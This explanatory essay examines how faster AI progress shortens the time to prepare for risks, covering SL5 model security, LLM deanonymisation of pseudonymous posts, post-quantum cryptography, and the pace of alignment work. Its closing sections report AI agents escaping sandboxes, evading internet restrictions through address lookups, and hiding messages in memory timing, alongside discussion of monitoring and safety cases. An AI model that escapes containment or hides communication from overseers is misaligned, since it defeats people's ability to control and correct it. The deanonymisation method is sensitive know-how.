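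Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to need SL5 most when it is close to automating its own AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, companies will at best reach SL5 just in time, and any delay would leave their models exposed when they are most worth stealing.

A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives a similar picture. It calls for a coordinated government effort over two to three years and estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. By this estimate, the United States would still be years from protecting its AI systems even if national security depended on it tomorrow. These estimates are less independent than they look, because people from RAND's 2024 study wrote the IFP proposal and several of the experts RAND consulted also advised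 the Task Force. Most of them want the work to go ahead, so they may stress its urgency, but advocates of a project are at least as likely to underestimate how long it will take.

The lead time for a research field is harder to state because no single date marks when the field is ready. A doctorate usually takes three to six years, and a new subject needs supervisors before it can have many students. If the first group takes five years to train and then trains the next, the second group will be ready after about ten years. Recruiting people who already have the skills is much faster. The SL5 Task Force had around 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100.

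Companies cannot hire people who know how to do something that nobody has worked out yet. For example, SL5 requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models. Thiergart and colleagues say that doing this reliably against skilled attackers is still an open research problem, so companies cannot put a date for solving it in a construction schedule.

### What can wait for better AI

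Some preparations may not be worth starting, because more capable AI will soon do them better. Taken much further, this argument would make alignment the only thing to work on now, because a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and nothing else we prepared would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems for us.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some tasks. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, expanding the search for drugs by hand will help only until that happens. They also think nanotechnology and techniques for shaping people's preferences can mostly wait, although a few people should know about them. But they reject the argument as a general rule and offer a test for when it fails.

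In terms of Mosca's timeline, preparation for a problem can wait if capable, aligned AI will arrive early enough for people to use its help before the problem arises. Some problems will come first. A politician or company chief could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, which would probably be easier than an AI takeover because that person would already have allies and authority. They would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

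Other problems arise late but have to be tackled early, before the opportunity closes. One reason is that early rules can set lasting precedents. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. This suggests that new rules could last too, but those were decades of ordinary progress, and rules may not last as long when progress is faster. For example, the EU changed the timetable for its high-risk AI rules before they began to apply.

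Time lags are a stronger reason to start early. A superintelligent adviser might draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to negotiate it and parliaments to ratify it. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so voters and boards may choose the leaders for a period of rapid progress well before it begins. Those leaders will also have little time to learn the subject once events speed up.

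Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, and could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has built superintelligence, that country has no reason to make such an offer. It also has little reason to keep an earlier promise, so the agreement would need enforcement that still works against a much stronger party.

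Governments could also delay some problems or get AI help sooner. They could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would postpone that problem until AI can help with it. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy may prevent officials from using the best AI at a critical moment, so a government could start testing secure systems and simplifying its purchasing now.

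The test depends on knowing roughly the order in which capabilities and problems will arrive, which is as uncertain as the dates. It also works only if people have good reason to trust the AI. The less likely that seems, the less work it makes sense to leave to AI.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Lead times can shrink under pressure. The EU took more than three years to bring its original Act into force but only about eight months to postpone the high-risk rules, although postponing obligations is much easier than creating them. The Covid-19 vaccines are better evidence, because regulators authorised the first within a year of the virus's discovery, when vaccines had typically taken many years. Even then, the notice period for the American meeting stayed the same.

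AI can also shorten the work, and will tend to shorten it most if the danger comes soon. For a secure data centre, it might speed up the mathematical proofs that the software does what it should, but have much less effect on pouring concrete or vetting staff. By the formula, if the yearly chance of arrival rose from 5% to 20%, a five-year project would have to shrink to about 14 months to keep the same 23% chance of being late. If AI only halved the project's length, that chance would be 43%.

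The formula also leaves out the value that a preparation often has before it is finished. Some of the AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, years before its last rules take effect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a smaller kind of SL5 facility that companies or governments could build today with proven technology. It would run finished models rather than train new ones. Its users would have to accept limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could put a dangerous model there while a full-scale facility was still being built.

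The SL5 Task Force has built its whole plan around this idea. It wants companies to do the slow work early so that they can switch on full protection within six months of deciding to, though they still have to recognise when to make that decision. If the threat has a 20% chance of arriving each year, it has an 11% chance of arriving during those six months, compared with 49% during a three-year project that starts only after the decision.

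The value of a partly finished preparation depends on what is missing. If the hospital has replaced the encryption on half its systems, it has protected roughly half its new records, but a shielded room with a hole in one wall provides very little protection against the attackers it was designed to stop.

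## How faster AI exposes data that is already out

A hospital that replaces its encryption protects the records it sends from then on, but not the ones somebody has already copied. A copied record keeps its old protection while the tools for reading it improve, so the people it describes could be exposed by any system built while the record still matters.

Much data becomes harmless with age. Bank cards expire, people move house, and few employers care about an opinion someone posted thirty years ago. Old data is less likely to do damage if it goes stale before anyone can use it, and faster AI progress leaves less time for that to happen. Someone who wrote about an illness under a false name in 2016 may have been right that nobody would bother to trace the post, but they couldn't have known what software would be able to do with it ten years later.

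### Old posts under a false name

Deanonymisation, or linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, predates today's AI. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Such attacks needed data organised in columns, which forum posts lack. Tracing a post's author could take a skilled investigator hours, and few people were worth that effort.

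In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues automated part of that work with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They showed that LLMs can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. These details narrow down who the writer could be but do not reveal a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could do all of the work, including identifying the writer.

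Researchers collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM removed names, web addresses and usernames from the profiles but left details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, and could decline to guess. It named somebody in 251 cases and was right in 226, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

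Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. An attacker who guesses only when nearly certain will have high precision and low recall.

A larger test involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An LLM summarised what each account revealed about its owner. Software converted the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people ended up close together, and picked the 100 nearest accounts for each LinkedIn profile. One LLM chose the most likely of these, and a more capable one checked the choice and rated its confidence. An attacker can trade recall for precision by accepting only matches above a certain rating. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

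| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI search without the LLM's final choice and check | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full attack, little reasoning in the final check | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Full attack, more reasoning in the final check | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last two rows show most directly why time matters, because the posts and models were the same and only the amount of reasoning changed. More reasoning made no clear difference at 90% precision, but at 99% the attack identified another nine people in every hundred. Anyone who has saved the posts can also run them through each new model.

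Abandoning an account and opening another may not help much. Lermen and colleagues split the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year, and the attack matched the two parts for a third of them at 99% precision. Writing less does help. In a test that used only comments about films, the attack correctly matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both halves of their data and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

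These people were probably easier to identify than the average user. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common on ordinary profiles. Even if they are right, lower recall would reduce precision. At 99% precision and 45% recall, the attack makes about one wrong guess for every 200 people. If it correctly identified only a tenth as many people but made just as many wrong guesses, its precision would be about 90%.

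Precision also falls when most of the people an attacker is looking for are not in the data. Suppose 10,000 pseudonymous accounts include only 100 whose owners are on the attacker's list. An attack that finds 45 of those owners but wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts makes 99 false identifications, so more than two-thirds of its answers are wrong. A stricter threshold helps. Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A stalker with a short list of candidates can check them by hand, but a government that acted on every match could harass many innocent people.

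The test closest to a real case used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, although they could not fully verify this.

They stress that AI mainly lowers the cost, because a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. At $1 to $4 each, investigating a million profiles with AI would cost $1 million to $4 million. Paying investigators $50 an hour to spend three hours on each profile would cost $150 million. Most people's privacy depended on that higher cost, whether or not they knew it.

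Websites can make it harder to download posts in bulk, and AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify anonymous users. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals, because the attack is made up of ordinary tasks such as summarising a profile or ranking a list. Download limits don't protect posts that others have already collected.

### Encrypted data in storage

Two computers exchanging a secret message usually first use public-key cryptography to agree on a key, which they then use to scramble the message. An eavesdropper who can't read the exchange can still record it, and anyone who later breaks the public-key step can use the recording to recover the key and then the message. Storing encrypted data for this purpose is called "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA),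 which breaks codes for the United States and secures its classified systems, warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing this. Some of the data they collect will stay sensitive indefinitely. As Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out, people can change a stolen password but not their face or fingerprints.

Governments have focused their preparations mostly on an attacker with a large quantum computer. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office told agencies that no known machine could break today's public-key methods, but that one might exist within the coming decade. Post-quantum encryption and signature methods are designed to resist such machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, published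 its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms will be slow. Qryptonic (2025), a security vendor, cites NIST's finding that replacing the widely used cipher Triple DES with its successor, AES, took 23 years. NIST expects the new transition to be much larger because it has to replace every public-key algorithm.

The American deadlines are far tighter. In March 2026, Regenscheid (2026) of NIST was still presenting a draft timetable for discouraging the old methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. In June, the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) moved the dates forward for the most valuable and sensitive federal systems.

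| Federal systems outside national security | Draft timetable | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important systems: agreeing on keys | 2035 | End of 2030 |
| Most important systems: digital signatures | 2035 | End of 2031 |
| Remaining systems | 2035 | 2035 |

In October NIST completed its own timetable. It now discourages the use of RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods, after 2030 at every key size it had approved (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). All these dates were set before the discoveries that AI companies disclosed at the end of the year.

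### The discoveries of late 2026

AI can make encryption breakable sooner in two ways. It can reduce the size of the quantum computer needed for a planned attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper published on 23 November used AI to make an attack on a common form of RSA more efficient. AI can also find new weaknesses in the mathematics that encryption depends on.

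On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of the second kind. An internal Claude model had studied lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's three post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on certain lattice problems being too hard even for a quantum computer to solve. Claude found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, and AI models wrote proofs that a computer can check.

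"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the computing resources needed for an attack grow as keys get longer. For the best previously known attacks, they grew exponentially, so a modest increase in key length made an attack vastly harder. Quasi-polynomial growth is much slower, so longer keys add less security than cryptographers had believed. However, the growth rate does not determine the resources needed at any particular key length. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), researchers who had reviewed the work said the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains.

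Anthropic had given the results on 16 November to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes NIST uses, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would matter at those sizes. It advised continuing the switch to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the methods they replace.

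Anthropic agreed that the result had no practical consequences for existing systems, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). But the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularities make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without those regularities. Rumours of a much worse break had circulated for days before the release, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left it to outsiders to reassure people.

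On 2 December the NSA and two other American cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement about discoveries that American AI companies had recently disclosed to them. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect the security of some cryptography now in use, but did not say which. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities and wanted companies and government to upgrade their systems faster.

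The same day, the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the actions the NSA asked for, including an inventory of every place where a system depends on cryptography. The next day, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. NIST also intends to retire the older methods sooner, but has not yet set new dates.

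On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement that the government's warning referred to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, which several news reports had linked to the warning. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. They have not revealed which systems are vulnerable or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

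Both companies did disclose that they are moving the replacement of their own cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems earlier. This is fairly strong evidence that they take the danger seriously, since rushing such a project is expensive and they know the details. It is weaker evidence of how soon anyone else has to finish, because AI companies are unusually attractive targets and have plenty of engineers.

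Two days earlier, Knodel (2026) had concluded in *How to Respond* that there was plenty of time to continue the change and that quantum computers able to break encryption were still far off. That is a reasonable view of the lattice result, but it is harder to apply to weaknesses that only the companies and the government can assess.

### One health record and two dates

Under Mosca's inequality, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret (X) plus the years needed to replace the encryption (Y) exceed the years until the encryption can be broken (Z). The inequality shows what an earlier break would mean for a patient. The dates in this example are invented because nobody has published a new estimate of Z based on the December disclosures.

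A hospital starts replacing its encryption in January 2027 and takes five years (Y). In January 2032, just before it finishes, it uses the old encryption to send another hospital a psychiatric report that must stay secret for eight years (X), until January 2040. An eavesdropper records the transfer. X + Y is 13. If the old encryption lasts until January 2042, 15 years after the replacement began (Z), the report stays secret two years longer than it needs to. If it lasts only until January 2035, Z is 8, and the eavesdropper can read the report five years before it stops being sensitive.

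A child's genetic test may have to stay secret for 70 years. The table compares the two records and also includes a hospital that finishes all the work in one year.

| Record | Replacement takes | Must stay secret until | Years readable if the break comes in 2042 | Years readable if it comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric report | 5 years | 2040 | 0 | 5 |
| Psychiatric report | 1 year | 2036 | 0 | 1 |
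| Genetic test | 5 years | 2102 | 60 | 67 |
| Genetic test | 1 year | 2098 | 56 | 63 |

The earlier date matters most for the psychiatric report, which would have been safe under the later one. The genetic test was at risk under either date, so a careful hospital would have stopped sending such tests under the old encryption years ago, whatever it believed about quantum computers or AI.

Replacing the encryption quickly still protects later tests, but it can't protect a test that an eavesdropper recorded in 2026. The hospital can only hope that the eavesdropper loses the file or never finds a way to read it.

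### Records that governments already hold

A government that decrypted years of stored messages would still have to read them, and the labour this takes used to limit mass surveillance. LLMs remove much of that labour. They can summarise a person's messages, connect them with travel and payment records, and flag whatever an official has asked about, at a cost closer to that of the deanonymisation attacks than to an analyst's salary. This makes stored data more dangerous even if the government collects no more of it.

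Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use attacks like theirs to unmask dissidents, journalists and activists. The same tools could also help police prevent violence, so the argument is mostly about who may search which records, and with whose permission.

In early 2026 that argument broke out between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a supplier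 should not dictate how the armed forces use a lawful product. At the end of February the department announced that it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

A promise to obey the law does not address the concern that the law permits too much, and Amodei's example was of something agencies may legally do. The department also had a point, because it is odd in a democracy for a company's terms of use to decide how much the state may watch its citizens. Those terms are also weak protection, because they stop applying when an agency switches to another supplier, while a statute on data that agencies buy would apply whichever model they used.

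Legislators wrote many surveillance rules when collecting information was the hard part, so the rules focus on wiretaps and searches. If AI makes analysis easy within a few years, a legislature that wants to limit that analysis has to act before agencies build their work around it. Later limits could stop further analysis but could not undo what officials had already learned.

### What an earlier date changes

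Organisations usually base how long they keep personal data on how long they will need it. European data-protection law already forbids keeping it longer than its purpose requires. If much better tools for reading data are close, organisations should also consider what a thief could do with the data a few years from now. A company that deletes customer messages after two years instead of ten has a fifth as many to lose in a break-in, assuming it receives about the same number each year. Deleting old data helps almost immediately, so it is one of the few measures still worth starting if the danger may be only a year away.

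Deletion has drawbacks. Doctors need old records, and some laws require organisations to keep them. A forum that wiped its archive each year would protect its members from deanonymisation but lose much of what makes it useful. Deletion also removes only the copies an organisation controls. The case for deletion is strongest for data that nobody uses and nobody has stolen yet, such as old server logs.

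The American deadlines for replacing encryption put key agreement a year ahead of digital signatures, because an eavesdropper can save an encrypted message now and read it after the break. A signature proves who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, and a forger has to wait for the break to fake one. An earlier break would weaken the case for leaving signatures until later, because forged software updates could do great damage as soon as they become possible. Vought also gives priority to systems holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030.

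Some signatures should be replaced without delay in any case. Many devices use a signature check built into a chip to control which software can run, and the NSA warns that such checks may be impossible to change after purchase. A government that buys such a device in 2027 may still be using it in 2040. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

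Acting early means choosing a method before researchers have finished testing it. In July 2026, a Claude model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. No system in use depended on HAWK, but a car maker that had already built it into millions of chips would have been worse off than a slower competitor.

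Cryptographers therefore recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to swap a system's algorithms easily. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, argued for it after an earlier attack on lattices turned out to contain a fatal mistake, and asked readers to imagine that nobody had found the mistake. In an agile system, an administrator can change the algorithm in the settings without rewriting the software. The equipment needs spare memory and processing power because the next algorithm may be larger or slower. It must also refuse old algorithms, or an attacker could trick two computers into using one that is no longer secure.

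Agility protects only the messages people send after the swap. To protect recordings, CIRG encourages hybrids, in which two computers agree on two keys by different methods and combine them, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Many current hybrids pair an older method with ML-KEM, which keeps messages safe if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM before large quantum computers exist. Once a quantum computer can break the older method, the messages' secrecy depends on ML-KEM alone.

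A hybrid of two unrelated post-quantum methods would last longer, but NIST's first three standards include only one method for agreeing on keys. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more methods, even less efficient ones. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the extra complexity first. That complexity is easiest to justify for long-lived secrets such as the genetic test, because if a single method fails, nobody can re-encrypt data that has already been recorded.

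## How the pace of progress limits safety work

The speed at which capabilities grow matters to alignment researchers, as well as when dangerous systems arrive, because they are still finding out what works and the systems they study keep changing. Engineers who replace old encryption, by contrast, already know what to install, and a hospital that wants to finish sooner can hire more of them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the acceleration matters for safety because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

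### A twelve-month project at double speed

Suppose a team needs 12 months to build and check a method for detecting deception in AI models. If capabilities grow at twice the old rate, models will advance as much in that time as they once did in 24 months. If the rate also climbs steadily during the project, from double the old rate to four times, they will advance as much as they once did in about 35 months. The team may have designed its method for the next model and have to use it on the one after that.

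To face only a year's worth of old growth at double speed, the team would have to finish in six months. Money can buy that only if enough of the work can be shared out. If S months of the project must happen in sequence, and the original team would need another P months for the rest, then with n times as many people the project takes

S + P/n

months. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, from splitting a calculation among many processors. In the table, S is 4 and P is 8.

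| Size of team | Months to finish | Old-rate growth spanned at double pace | At four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 2 times | 8 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 4 times | 6 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 4.8 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 100 times | 4.1 | 8 months | 16 months |

If the pace of progress doubles, a team four times as large can keep up. If it quadruples, no team is large enough, because the four months of sequential work would see as much growth as 16 months did before. Real teams would do worse than the formula implies, since newcomers need training and larger teams spend more time coordinating.

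### Research that has to happen in order

Some research has to be done in sequence, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls serial depth. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, people may need to start early, because adding researchers later brings diminishing returns. Ord weighed this against several other reasons for working sooner or later, and was least certain of this one. Examples in the business literature suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

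Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment needs new theory, is much more worried. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those person-years divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, the 25-year pieces can be finished with a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI two years closer, those pieces finish a year late, even if the same person completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

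Soares aimed this argument at researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work advances alignment even more. In the example, they give up scarce calendar time in exchange for work that people hired later could have done. The 25 years are hypothetical, and Soares says the real situation is more complicated, but thinks the bottleneck is the work that must be done in sequence.

A thousand people can watch a thousand conversations to observe how existing models behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is much harder to divide among many people. Soares cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as advances that probably needed one person to spend years rethinking a subject. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, trained in a flawed framework but young enough to replace it. A field that needed three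 such generational changes could not complete them in five years, however much attention and money it attracted once powerful AI was close.

One reader of the essay objected that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial (each step depends on the one before), while wartime engineering shows how much a large workforce can speed up work. Supporters of Soares's view can answer that alignment is not yet an engineering problem with a clear specification. The same reader pointed out that deciding where researchers should spend their time requires knowledge, which may come from research that can be divided among many people. A theorist who spends ten years on the wrong framework also uses up time available for serial work.

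If AI companies face the same limit, serial work slows their progress as well as safety work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by either the available effort or the means of dividing and coordinating it, whichever is scarcer. For example, engineers improving a robot factory have to repeatedly find, make and test changes. Without a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, adding engineers would not remove the wait. Teams of AI agents are one tool that lets a project use more effort in parallel.

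Better tools of this sort also help safety researchers, so their net effect depends on which side has more work left that can't be divided. Capability researchers have an advantage because they can often run a test and see immediately whether a change improved the model. An alignment researcher who tests for deception may not know whether the model has become honest or has only learned to pass the test.

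### Fewer warnings and fewer second chances

People usually make dangerous technology safer by letting it fail on a small scale and correcting the cause, and each step takes time. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, the first clear warning sign appears 24 months before AI is capable enough for the same failure to be catastrophic. Suppose also that each attempt to notice a problem, find its cause, train a fix and test it takes four months and has a 30% chance of success.

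| Pace | Warning time | Attempts completed | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 24 months | 6 | 88% |
| Double | 12 months | 3 | 66% |
| Four times | 6 months | 1 | 30% |
| Eight times | 3 months | 0 | 0% |

The figures are illustrative. Researchers would improve their odds if they learned from each failure, but every attempt could fail if nobody understood the cause.

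Deciding whether a warning threshold has been crossed also uses up warning time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If AI progress doubled in speed, a delay of that length would cover more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

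Faster progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic had become less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models score so close to the maximum on a saturated test that it no longer shows how much more they can do. Evaluators then have to write harder tests, which takes about as long as before unless AI helps.

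Faster progress also makes evidence from weaker models less useful. A company has to judge a new model partly by what it learned from older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with previous models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a company releases a model every six months and the pace of progress doubles, the gap between successive models doubles too, and evidence from one becomes a weaker guide to the next.

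### Safety that rests on limited capabilities

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review of the same report, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment carried a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

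The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

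A "low" rating reached in this way is temporary because it depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. If they would have stayed that weak for another two years at the old pace, they will stay so for only one year at double the pace. Anthropic would have to replace that reassurance with better alignment or better safeguards within the year. Its rating for this threat had already risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

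Anthropic also gains some time by holding models back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a message in which Dario Amodei says the company first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The delay gives outsiders more warning but does little about misalignment inside the company, where staff are already using the model.

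### OpenAI's pause

In 2026, OpenAI had to build some of its safeguards after they were needed. In July, models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did so because capabilities had sped up considerably and it had promised to step in if they began to outpace its ability to ensure safety.

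OpenAI used those weeks to tighten security and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these changes brought significant costs and delays to research, and required an estimated 20% more computing power for the monitored model activity. Under the new rules, staff who received a serious alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

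The next failure came on 20 September, when an AI agent in training was using a stored copy of the web to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Its searches failed, so it tested its network access and found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It used this system to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France, got the correct answer, and sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

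OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, a structured, evidence-based argument that it was safe to proceed. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the model involved.

During the pause, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training systems. After the July incident, it had kept a few services connected to the internet for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. They also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that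 the agents found a way to send each other messages through the timing of a processor's memory.

Several things changed as a result:

- Frontier training now runs without live internet access, on a stored copy of the web.
- A central "Control Room" can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

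This was a lot to achieve in eleven days and the weeks that followed, and most of it was work that many engineers and agents could do at once. It dealt mainly with containment. The agent had looked for a way around its restrictions even though, by OpenAI's account, the training already penalised that behaviour correctly. Closing the gap in the network does not explain why the agent tried. A faster switch also does not help people decide whether to use it, which was the decision that delayed them on 20 September.

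OpenAI wants safety cases to become a condition for continuing any frontier training run of this type. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the eleven-day pause, describes them as a goal and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

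### Whether alignment training carries over

Fast progress would be less of a problem if training that makes a model behave well also worked in situations nobody had tested. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found encouraging signs that it can in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training them on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

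The last result shows a risk of rushing. Training a model on the test it failed is the obvious quick fix, and the resulting score suggests success even if the failure remains.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over better than others, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens. If he is right, researchers have to check each new setting separately, and faster progress gives them more settings to check each year.

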